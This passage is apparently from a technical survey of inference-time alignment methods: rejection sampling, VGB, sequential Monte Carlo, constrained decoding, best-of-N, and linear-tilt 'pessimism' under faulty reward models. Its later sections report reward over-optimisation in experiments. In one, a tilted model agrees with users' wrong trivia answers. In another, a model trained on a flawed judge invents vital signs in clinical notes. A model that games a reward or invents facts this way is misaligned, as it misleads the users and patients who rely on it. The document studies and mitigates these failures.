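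VGB's advantage over per-step rejection is that it doesn't need more accurate value estimates for longer responses. In the three-letter example, a constant error of 10% ruins the per-step sampler at 10,000 letters, but VGB still reaches any desired accuracy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with length. Whole-response rejection is exact in this example, but it needs (3/2)^H draws for H letters, or about 4 × 10^17 for 100 letters.

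The guarantee is weaker if V̂ is accurate only on average over partial responses from the target. VGB then gives each response at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its target probability, except for responses that together make up a share δ of the target. Typical target responses can still be reached, but their frequencies may be far from those in the target.

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the output. In the three-response example, with the value of the shared token underestimated as 1, the first complete response is B 36% of the time. The target probability of B is 31%, so the output is still biased, though less than that of the per-step sampler, which produces B 40% of the time.

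One test used the Dyck grammar, the set of correctly balanced bracket strings. The researchers trained a small model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. The model rarely made mistakes on typical strings but did much worse on strings that began with many round brackets. The researchers gave it a prefix of 16 round brackets and trained a value function on 10,000 of its completions. They compared VGB with best-of-N and rejection sampling on blocks, at many block lengths and numbers of candidates. No setting of either method beat VGB on both the share of correct completions and the number of different correct ones.

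On 12 other unusual openings, VGB's output was closer to the target than the per-step sampler's once the value function had trained for a few rounds. VGB also used fewer model queries than whole-response rejection. The set of possible strings was too large to measure error directly, so the comparison used an indirect measure.

In the code test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid test cases each, VGB's average error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for the per-step sampler. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects they used and in the share of distinct test cases. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that VGB's benefits mostly require extra computation.

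VGB also helped without a trained value function. For the sentence without the letter "e", the researchers set V̂ to zero once an "e" appeared and otherwise to α^(H−h), where α is a guess at the probability that one more token avoids the letter. The choice of α doesn't affect the per-step sampler, because it scales every allowed next token equally, but it changes how often VGB deletes tokens. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the per-step sampler's.

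### How accurate must the estimates be?

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of V̂ by its Bellman error, the smallest ε such that, for every prefix, the ratio of V̂(prefix) to the average of V̂ one step later under the base model lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. These ratios are the factors in the formula for π̂/π*. If V̂ is exact for complete responses and its Bellman error is zero, it is the true value function, up to a constant.

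The per-step sampler's total variation distance (TV) from the target is provably at most 2Hε for responses of H steps, where ε is the Bellman error. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 over 100 steps therefore requires a Bellman error of at most 0.0005. The bound can be very pessimistic. In the letter example with values 10% too high after an a, the Bellman error is 0.05, so the bound for 100 letters is 10, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. The actual TV is 0.19, because the factors in this example are above 1 after an a and below 1 after a b, so they largely cancel.

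Two lower bounds apply to any method that can only sample next steps from the base model and look up V̂ for prefixes. The first assumes only that V̂ never changes by more than a factor of L from one step to the next, so its values for partial responses need not be useful guidance. Under this assumption, reaching a TV of one third takes time at least proportional to L^(2H/3) in the worst case. In the proof, more than half of the target's probability can be reached only through a random sequence of choices. Because V̂ contains no information about that sequence, the sampler must try a substantial share of the possible sequences.

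If the Bellman error is at most ε, the lower bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For 100 steps, this is 575 when ε is 0.1 but only 1.9 when ε is 0.01. If ε is c/H for some constant c, the bound never exceeds e^(2c/3), so it no longer grows exponentially with H.

Zhu and Lu show that the cost is then in fact polynomial. Sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial responses, reaches a TV of δ if the number of parallel responses is at least

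L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ).

With ε of order 1/H, the total time grows like L⁶H²/δ, but the constants are large. For H = 100, ε = 0.01, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 12 million parallel responses.

The per-step sampler's finished responses can also serve as proposals for Metropolis–Hastings. At each step the program draws several candidates, picks one with probability proportional to V̂, and records the candidates' average V̂. These averages provide an exact correction when the program decides whether to replace its current response. The program's running time grows like L·H³ and only logarithmically in 1/δ.

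The exponential lower bound is consistent with VGB's guarantee, which tolerates a constant error, because the two results measure different errors. VGB's guarantee requires V̂ to be within a constant factor of the true value at every prefix. A constant Bellman error lets V̂ drift by a factor of 1 + ε at each step, so it can be wrong by a factor of (1 + ε)^H by the end. A Bellman error of c/H keeps the total drift below a factor of e^c, which satisfies VGB's condition. An estimate can also satisfy that condition with a larger Bellman error. The delayed estimate, for example, has a constant Bellman error but is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86.

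Golowich and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo can do worse than simple rejection when the value function is perfect. Even with per-step weights of at most 2, it can need on the order of √H parallel responses for a small error, whereas rejection at every step needs one. This is because it chooses which partial responses to copy at each step by comparing their weights within the batch, which causes the same finite-batch bias as importance resampling. Their alternative keeps N partial responses but replaces the weighted copying with rejection. It picks a partial response at random, draws its next token, and accepts with probability proportional to the new value divided by the old. With N = 1, this is the per-step sampler.

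Keeping more partial responses reduces the damage from an inexact V̂, but it can't remove all dependence on length. Suppose a method uses V̂ only up to the current step to decide which partial responses to keep. Golowich and colleagues prove that if V̂ can be off by a constant factor of about 20, the number of partial responses the method needs grows nearly as fast as log H. VGB avoids this limit because it can undo a choice after seeing later values.

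### Rejecting tokens that break a rule

Often the score is a hard constraint that a program can check as the text grows, such as the syntax of a database query. The usual method tests every token in the vocabulary at each position, removes the forbidden ones, and samples from the rest. This can be very slow when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (AWRS) uses rejection to avoid testing most of the vocabulary. The program draws a token and tests whether it is allowed. If the token is forbidden, the program removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. Removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative odds of the allowed ones, so the accepted token has exactly the same distribution as if the program had tested the whole vocabulary.

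Write z for the total probability of the allowed tokens. Plain rejection needs 1/z tests on average. The adaptive version tests a forbidden token x only if it comes up before the first allowed one, which happens with probability p(x)/(p(x) + z), so the mean number of tests is

1 + Σ_{forbidden x} p(x)/(p(x) + z).

Suppose z is 0.01, one forbidden token has probability 0.9, and 900 other forbidden tokens share the remaining 0.09 equally. Plain rejection then takes 100 tests on average, most of them on the same forbidden token, while the adaptive version takes about 11.

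As in the earlier example of a banned token, the complete response doesn't follow the base model's distribution conditioned on the constraint, because the sampler in effect gives every allowed prefix the same value. Correcting the output requires the product of z over all positions, which is small if the model strongly preferred forbidden tokens at any position.

Computing z exactly would require testing every token, so the program estimates it. After accepting a token, it keeps drawing until it accepts a second one, still without returning rejected tokens to the pool. If ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance and n is the number rejected across the two rounds, the estimate is (1 − ψ)/(n + 1). For example, if the only forbidden token has probability 0.9, the estimate is 1 with probability 0.01, 0.5 with probability 0.09, and 0.05 with probability 0.9,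 which averages to the true value of 0.1. Sequential Monte Carlo can use such unbiased estimates as weights, and its output approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of parallel texts grows.

On a task that required strings matching a complex pattern, the adaptive sampler took 0.13 seconds per string, while testing every token in the vocabulary took 6.91 seconds, about 50 times as long. The adaptive sampler typically tested only two or three tokens per position. The researchers tested the full vocabulary only on this task because it was too slow on the others.

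The table compares the adaptive sampler with and without the correction, which used five parallel texts.

| Task | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.781 | 0.903 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Inferring a planner's goal | 0.18 | 0.528 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
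| Pattern matching | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The correction didn't help on the last two tasks, where the checker allows a token only if some valid ending remains. On the other tasks, a text can pass every check and still reach a dead end, so shifting computation to other texts helps. The accuracy figures measure usefulness and don't show how closely the output followed the conditioned distribution.

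### Learning where to set the bound

Per-step rejection with graded rewards needs an upper bound on the value after the next step. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, using a single bound that holds for all prefixes can require up to e^20, or about 485 million, draws per step. A tighter bound for each prefix would help, but the tightest one requires finding the best possible next step, which is difficult.

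*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a function to predict a suitable bound from the text so far. Let v be the log of V̂ after the next step. The sampler accepts that step with probability min(1, exp(v − b − τ)), where b is the function's prediction for the current prefix and τ is a constant margin. This caps the weights, as in the earlier section on bounds that are too low, but the cap varies with the prefix.

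The user sets a limit δ on how often the next step may exceed the cap. Chernoff's inequality then gives the margin. For any λ > 0,

P(v − b ≥ τ) ≤ e^(−λτ) · E[e^(λ(v − b))],

and choosing τ = (1/λ)·(log(1/δ) + log E[e^(λ(v − b))]) makes the right side equal to δ. Training chooses b and λ, with λ above 2, to minimise an upper bound on the sampling error. The better b predicts the next log value, the smaller the margin, and the fewer draws the sampler needs.

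Madhow and colleagues prove that the TV between this sampler and per-step rejection with the same V̂ and a safe bound is at most

[2δ/(1 − c)²] · Σ_t exp(J_t + 2ε₀).

The sum runs over the steps of a response. J_t is the lowest value the training objective can reach at step t, ε₀ accounts for the limited amount of training data, and c is the largest probability, over all prefixes, that the next step exceeds the cap. If the log values at each step have a standard deviation of about 0.1 around their predictions, then δ = 0.00001 and c = 0.5 give a bound of about 0.02 for 100 steps, ignoring the training error.

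The reference sampler also uses V̂, so this bound does not measure the distance from π*. A second theorem covers the effect of errors in V̂, but it multiplies them by e^(2B)/2, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 240 million, so the theorem guarantees a small error only if the value estimates are almost perfect.

The theory covers models that write one token at a time, but the experiments used diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many steps. One test asked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with A, B and C. Each correct first letter earned a third of a point. At a temperature of 0.1, per-step rejection with a single bound multiplied the amount of generation by 12.6 and reached an average reward of 0.923. The learned bounds multiplied it by 1.6 and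 reached 0.917. The test set δ to 0.5, which makes the theoretical bound greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. The average rewards suggest that the two samplers behave similarly, but their distributions could differ more than the averages do.

### When it is safe to abandon a draft

The methods so far replace a token or block and continue the same response. Others save compute by abandoning unpromising drafts. Speculative rejection, for example, generates many drafts in parallel, scores them while they are unfinished, and stops those with the lowest scores. It is designed to find a high-reward response and generally doesn't sample from π*.

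Whole-response rejection can also abandon drafts without changing its output. The sampler accepts y if its random number u is below exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which is the same as requiring

r(y) > r_max + β·log u.

The right-hand side does not depend on the draft, so the program can draw u before it generates the first token. This fixes the reward that the draft must exceed to be accepted. Once no possible completion can exceed this threshold, the program can stop generating and begin the next trial with a new u. Stopping early saves tokens without changing the response that any run returns or the number of trials it takes.

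In the three-response example, the first token of B rules out A and C. B's raw weight is 2 and the largest is 8, so the program can stop after that token whenever u is at least 2/8 = 0.25. It can never stop after the token that A and C share, because C may still follow and is always accepted. The average number of tokens generated falls only from 10 to about 9.1.

Abandoning the draft with the lower expected score instead would be a mistake. The first token shared by A and C has an expected score of 1.47, and B's first token has an expected score of 2. A rule that dropped every draft with the lower score would remove C, the response with the highest reward, along with A. It would always return B, so its output distribution would have a TV distance of 0.69 from the target.

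The saving is much larger when a draft can break a constraint early and can't recover. A draft that must avoid the letter "e" can score no higher than zero once an "e" appears. At the earlier pass rate of six in 10,000 for 32 tokens, and if every token is equally likely to break the rule, an average draft stops after about five tokens. The sampler still needs about 1,700 drafts for one success, but it writes 85% fewer tokens. If a reward model could still give any score after the last sentence, the sampler can't safely stop a draft early.

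More generally, let s(y) be the probability that a draft that would become y survives every early check, and let a(y) be the probability that the sampler accepts it at the end. The output is proportional to π_ref(y)·s(y)·a(y), so it follows π* if and only if s(y)·a(y) is proportional to the raw weight. A rule that sometimes abandons drafts that could still pass therefore keeps the samples exact only if it removes all such drafts at the same rate or the final test corrects for the difference. Stopping drafts at random satisfies this condition but wastes compute.

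### Does in-flight rejection leave quality unbiased?

*Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) applies early stopping to generating training data. A language model writes a problem and then its solution, and simple programs check the text after each stage for arithmetic errors, bad formatting and signs of made-up content. The method abandons a draft as soon as it fails a check, and the remaining drafts must still pass a final evaluation. Across five models and seven sets of problems, the method used 11% to 77% fewer tokens than generating every draft in full.

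Chowdhury and colleagues also claim to prove that early rejection doesn't bias the quality of the retained samples. Let q be 1 if a draft would pass the final evaluation when completed and 0 otherwise, and let M_t be the expected value of q given the first t stages. The average change in M_t as a draft grows is zero. A standard theorem then implies that if τ is the stage at which the program stops, the average of M_τ equals the average of q under full generation.

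The theorem is correct, but its average includes the abandoned drafts. Suppose that half of all drafts would eventually pass, and that an early check flags half of the drafts to be abandoned. Of the flagged drafts, 20% would have passed, compared with 80% of the others. The average at the moment of stopping is 0.5·0.2 + 0.5·0.8 = 0.5, consistent with the theorem. The check is useful because it raises the pass rate among the drafts the program keeps from 50% to 80%.

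The theorem also does not show that the accepted samples follow the base model conditioned on passing. In this example, the early check discards a fifth of the drafts that would have passed, so the TV distance from that target is 0.2. The discarded drafts may also differ systematically from those that are kept. If some solutions contain an arithmetic slip that is later corrected, a check that stops at the first slip removes them all, and the training data contain no examples of self-correction. The output is exact if the early checks reject only drafts that can no longer pass the final evaluation.

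Wrongly abandoned drafts also reduce the savings. Suppose a check halfway through each draft means the average draft uses 25% fewer tokens, but the share of all drafts that end in a passing sample falls from 50% to 40%. The tokens needed per passing sample then fall from the equivalent of 2 full drafts to 1.875, a saving of only 6%.

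## Does exact sampling help when the reward is wrong?

So far, we have measured error as distance from π*. But π* depends on the reward model, whose score is only a proxy for how correct or helpful an answer is. A faulty reward model adds a second error, the gap between π* and what the user wants. More draws or a better selection rule bring the samples closer to π* but don't reduce this second error, and if it is large, getting closer to π* can make the answers worse.

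### How one over-scored response takes over

We earlier added a response D to the three-response example. D has a base probability of one in a million and a raw weight of 1,000 at β = 1, so its reward is 6.91. Suppose this score is a mistake and D is worth no more than A, whose reward is 0. The other three scores are correct. We write r for the reward model's score and r* for the true reward.

| β | Share of D in π* | Average score r | Average true reward r* | Mean draws per exact sample |
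|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.42 | 1.25 | 169,000 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 6.77 | 0.05 | 972,000 |
| 0.25 | 99.98% | 6.91 | 0.0004 | 1 million |

As β falls, the average score rises but the true reward falls sharply. D becomes more likely than C once β is below 0.45, which is D's score advantage (4.83) divided by the log of the ratio of their base probabilities (10.8). This threshold depends only on the log of the base probabilities, so even if a bad response is very rare under the base model, its rarity does little to prevent it from being sampled.

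A poor approximation of π* avoids the problem. At β = 0.25, a uniform race with 100 draws includes D in one run in 10,000. It returns C about 97% of the time, and its average true reward is 2.04, although its TV distance from π* is 0.9997. With ten million draws, the race samples almost exactly from π*, but its average true reward is below 0.001.

An experiment in *How to post-train on a surrogate* shows the same effect with a real model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted distribution exactly. The reward came from a judge prompted to favour agreement with the user. The exact tilt at β = 0.25 raised the error rate from the base model's 3.1% to 37.7%.

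### How much damage can a faulty reward do?

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its average squared error on the base model's responses:

ε² = E_{π_ref}[ (r(y) − r*(y))² ].

In the example, ε is only 0.007 because the base model almost never produces D. A test on 10,000 base draws would miss the error 99% of the time.

The average coverage limits how much a small ε can hurt. Write C(q) for the base model's average of (q/π_ref)², where q is any distribution over responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amount by which the reward model overestimates q is

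E_q[r − r*] = E_{π_ref}[ (q/π_ref)·(r − r*) ] ≤ √(C(q)·ε²).

At β = 1, C(π*) is 2.30, the bound is 0.010 and the actual overestimate is 0.004. At β = 0.25, C(π*) is about a million, and both the bound and the actual overestimate are 6.91.

Some loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any coverage C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case with reward error at most ε in which some distribution with coverage at most C beats the algorithm's average true reward by at least

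√(C·ε²)/4.

This holds however many draws the algorithm makes. A simple case shows why the loss grows this way. Divide the base model's responses into k equally likely groups, and suppose that the reward model gives every response the same score. In one group the true reward is higher than the score by ε√k, and elsewhere the score is correct. The average squared error is then ε², and a distribution that returns only responses from the better group has coverage k. The scores are the same whichever group is better, so for at least one choice of the better group, an algorithm returns a response from it at most 1/k of the time and loses at least ε√k·(1 − 1/k).

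### Why best-of-N improves and then degrades

Best-of-N has no β, so N determines both how much computation it uses and how strongly it selects. When D is over-scored in the example, the average true reward of best-of-N is 0.28 for one draw, 2.07 for 100, 0.76 for a million and almost zero for ten million.

Huang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and compare best-of-N with any distribution of coverage C. If N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in average true reward is at most a constant times

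R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term falls with N because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because selecting from N draws can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to N, so the output's coverage can be as large as N.

The second term also limits overestimation for every other rule that returns one of N draws, including truncated rejection sampling and the uniform race. A cap on the weights has a similar effect because it limits the coverage of the accepted responses. Both truncations therefore protect against rare responses whose reward is overestimated, although they increase the distance from π*.

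If N is chosen to balance the two terms, the shortfall shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the unavoidable loss shrinks like ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has a shortfall of at least ε^(2/3), up to log factors, even though some distribution with small coverage does well.

The guarantee is better if the comparison distribution also has a small largest weight C∞. About C∞·log(R_max/ε) draws then give a shortfall of order √(C∞·ε²), again up to log factors. If the true reward is pass/fail and the comparison is the base model conditioned on a correct answer, C∞ equals C. With a well-chosen N, the guarantee is then close to the best any method can achieve.

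### When do more samples hurt?

These bounds describe worst cases. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares the scores of correct and incorrect responses in order to explain when accuracy falls on a particular problem. Best-of-N selects a correct response only if the highest-scoring correct response in the batch outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

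With two draws, accuracy is higher than with one exactly when a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many draws, accuracy depends on whether the scores of correct or incorrect responses have the heavier upper tail. As the number of draws grows, accuracy can therefore keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall.

Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy rises and then falls towards zero if correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread. The largest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n), and setting the two maxima equal gives a turning point near

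n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, n* is about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25 but only 7 for σ_w = 1.5. The formula is a rough guide, since it ignores the share of correct responses and uses an approximation for large n.

The same assumptions show what happens to the exact exponential tilt. The average of exp(r/β) over a normal distribution is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by

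exp( (μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²) ).

When the means differ by 1, σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.25, the best β is 0.56, which raises accuracy from 50% to 71%. At β = 0.28 accuracy is back to 50%, and at β = 0.2 it is 12%. A better sampler cannot change these figures, because they are the accuracies of π*.

Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses per pair. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Across several reward models, correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. Under the normal model, this combination makes best-of-N accuracy rise and then fall as N grows. Accuracy did fall in some of their tests, but in others it levelled off or kept rising.

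They also propose a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 draws, a program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. It stops once the lower-mean distribution has the larger spread and the estimated n* is at most the number of draws so far. With a reward model that often made accuracy fall as draws increased, the rule was more accurate than using every draw on the datasets where accuracy fell, and it used fewer samples. It didn't improve accuracy where more draws kept helping. The rule also depends on the higher-scoring group being the correct one, which can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

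### Replacing the exponential with a linear tilt

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which separates the strength of the selection from the number of draws. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, so the objective becomes

E_q[r(y)] − (β/2)·(C(q) − 1).

This penalty grows with the same coverage that controls the damage from reward errors. For a distribution that always returns D, at β = 0.25, the KL penalty is 0.25·log(10⁶), or 3.45, which is half of D's score, while the χ² penalty is about 125,000.

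The solution follows from comparing the marginal gain from each response. Raising the weight w of a response y changes the objective at a rate proportional to r(y) − β·w(y). At the optimum this quantity equals the same constant λ for every response with positive probability, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. Responses with scores below λ get no probability, so the solution is the linear tilt described earlier,

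w(y) = max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ again makes the weights average 1. An increase of β in the score adds 1 to a positive weight, whereas in the exponential tilt it multiplies the weight by e.

In the example with D, the linear tilt at β = 0.05 returns C more than 99.9% of the time and D about once in 8,600 runs. Its average true reward is 2.08. The exponential tilt's average true reward never exceeds 1.28 at any β, because D dominates the samples before C becomes common enough. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the exponential tilt can miss the best possible guarantee however β is chosen.

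The full algorithm is:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over these N responses is 1.
3. Set the cap M to (R_max − λ)/β.
4. Run the capped rejection sampler on N new draws, with a fresh base draw as the fallback.

Step 2 only requires sorting the scores. The program first solves for λ as if every response had a positive weight, which gives the average score minus β. If any scores are below this λ, it removes the lowest one and solves again with the rest, repeating until λ lies between the removed scores and the remaining ones.

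The cap in step 3 doesn't clip any weight, because no score exceeds R_max. It is also moderate, because the weights are at most 1 + R_max/β, as mentioned earlier. This limit holds because max(0, r − λ) averages β and is at least r − λ, so λ is at least the average score minus β, and hence at least −β. About R_max/β draws, times a log factor, are therefore enough to make failure unlikely, whereas an exponential tilt can need exponentially many.

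### Why more draws don't break the guarantee

Let q be any distribution we want to compete with, and let π_χ be the linear tilt with the exact λ. The shortfall of the algorithm's average true reward, compared with q's, has four parts:

1. The reward model may underestimate q, by at most √(C(q)·ε²).
2. The average score of π_χ may be lower than that of q. Because π_χ maximises the penalised objective, this difference is at most (β/2)·(C(q) − C(π_χ)).
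3. The reward model may overestimate π_χ, by at most √(C(π_χ)·ε²), which is no more than (β/2)·C(π_χ) + ε²/(2β).
4. The sampler's output may differ from π_χ, which costs at most R_max times the TV between them.

The terms with C(π_χ) cancel in the sum, leaving

√(C(q)·ε²) + (β/2)·C(q) + ε²/(2β) + R_max·TV.

Setting β to ε/√C(q) makes the first three terms add up to 2√(C(q)·ε²), which is within a factor of eight of the unavoidable loss. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form, with somewhat larger constants, for the case where the program estimates λ.

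The number of draws, N, affects only the sampling error and the error in estimating λ, and both shrink as N grows. Here a more exact sampler does help, because its target already limits the damage from reward errors. True performance can still fall as N grows if a small batch beat the guarantee, but for a large enough N it can't fall below the guaranteed level.

The best β depends on ε and C(q), which an operator usually doesn't know. The method also needs on the order of 1/ε draws, more than the ε^(−2/3) or so that best-of-N needs at its best N. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that achieves the smaller loss must have this dependence on 1/ε.

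### Tests of inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N on GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used several small open models and four reward models. If the rejection sampler accepted none of the N draws, they returned the best of them instead of a fresh draw from the base model.

The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for the weakest of the four reward models, OASST, and one of the strongest, ARMO-RM. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws, and pessimism used the best β tested.

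| Base model and task | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |

The standard errors are one to two points on GSM8K and six to ten on MATH. With the weak reward model, best-of-N made all of these base models less accurate, while pessimism made them slightly more accurate. With the strong reward model, best-of-N did as well as pessimism or better. On one GSM8K problem that the researchers examined, ARMO-RM scored the best correct response above every incorrect one, so a large N led to the right answer and a penalty could only make that less likely.

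The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers chose β for the best result but fixed N. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well, and attribute this to the pass/fail true reward, for which C∞ equals C. The measured advantage of pessimism is therefore that its accuracy is less sensitive to the number of draws. Over a range of β, its accuracy stayed nearly steady or rose as N increased. At small β it declined somewhat, which the researchers attribute to the best-of-N fallback. The experiments don't test the larger advantage that the theory predicts when C∞ is much larger than C. A small trial on open-ended chat prompts was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

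### Correcting the reward before tilting

A safer tilt limits the damage from D but doesn't correct D's score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* studies how to find such errors with a few expert labels before developers train a model on the reward. Labeling draws from the base model is inefficient, since D would appear only once in a million draws.

The proposed method, envelope sampling, starts from π_j, the model already optimised for the faulty judge. It considers every correction to the judge's scores within a set size limit. For each output, it finds the highest probability that the tilted model could give that output after any such correction, and then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. If the only limit is that a correction can't vary by more than S between outputs, an output with probability s under π_j has its probability multiplied by

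1 / [ s + (1 − s)·exp(−S/β) ]

before the rescaling. This factor is close to 1 for an output that π_j nearly always produces and close to exp(S/β) for a very rare one. The resulting samples include outputs that the judge may have over-scored and others that optimisation has made rare.

A rejection sampler can draw from this distribution by generating outputs from π_j and accepting each with probability exp(−S/β) times the factor. This is practical only when S/β is moderate. In a simulation with only five possible outputs and β = 0.5, the mean number of proposals per accepted sample was 240,000 for S = 7 and 13 million for S = 9.

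The paper proves that envelope samples have an advantage over base samples in a simplified problem with one good output and K equally over-scored bad ones. The proof assumes a strong tilt and labels that correct only the outputs they describe. If the bad outputs have a combined base probability p, finding them all takes about (K/p)·log K labels with base samples and K·log K with envelope samples. No other way of drawing the labelled outputs can improve on K·log K by more than a constant factor. The trivia experiment fits this prediction. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope samples and more than 14,000 base samples. After 256 labelled samples, the tilted model's error rate was 2.1% with envelope samples and still above 33% with base samples.

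In a more realistic test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a larger model judged their completeness. The judge scored notes too highly when they contained invented vital signs. Another language model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's scoring rules, and the researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the revised scores.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
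|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labels on base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. A language model supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians, so these figures don't establish clinical accuracy.

The researchers chose S so that the sampler accepted 80% of its proposals. This can't shift the distribution by more than 0.2 in total variation distance, so the labelled notes came from a distribution close to π_j. The paper also reports that labelling draws directly from π_j was enough in the clinical and trivia tests. The extra reweighting helped in simulations where the judge over-scored several bad outputs by different amounts.

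### When the exponential tilt is still a good choice

The exponential tilt provably maximizes its own objective, so the linear tilt does worse if the scores are right and KL is the penalty that matters. In the original three-response example at β = 1, the linear tilt achieves a J of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for π*. A strong linear tilt also removes every response with a score below λ, whereas the exponential tilt keeps some probability on everything the base model can produce.

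For pass/fail scores, linear and exponential tilts form the same family. Each gives one weight to all passing responses and another to all failing ones, so any linear tilt matches an exponential tilt at some β or in the limit as β goes to zero. A program that checks answers also can't score a wrong response far above the correct ones. Suppose 10% of the base model's responses are correct and pass, 1% are wrong but pass, and the rest are wrong and fail. As the tilt gets stronger, the share of correct responses rises from 10% towards 91% without ever falling, so an exact sampler is useful here even though the checker makes mistakes.

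For graded scores, an operator can limit the reward model's overestimate by raising β. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, the coverage of π* is at most exp(R_max/β), so the reward model overestimates the average reward of π* by at most ε·exp(R_max/(2β)). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.5, this is 2.7ε. However, a higher β also reduces the gain in reward when the scores are right. The lowest safe β depends on rare over-scored responses, which a test on samples from the base model will probably miss.
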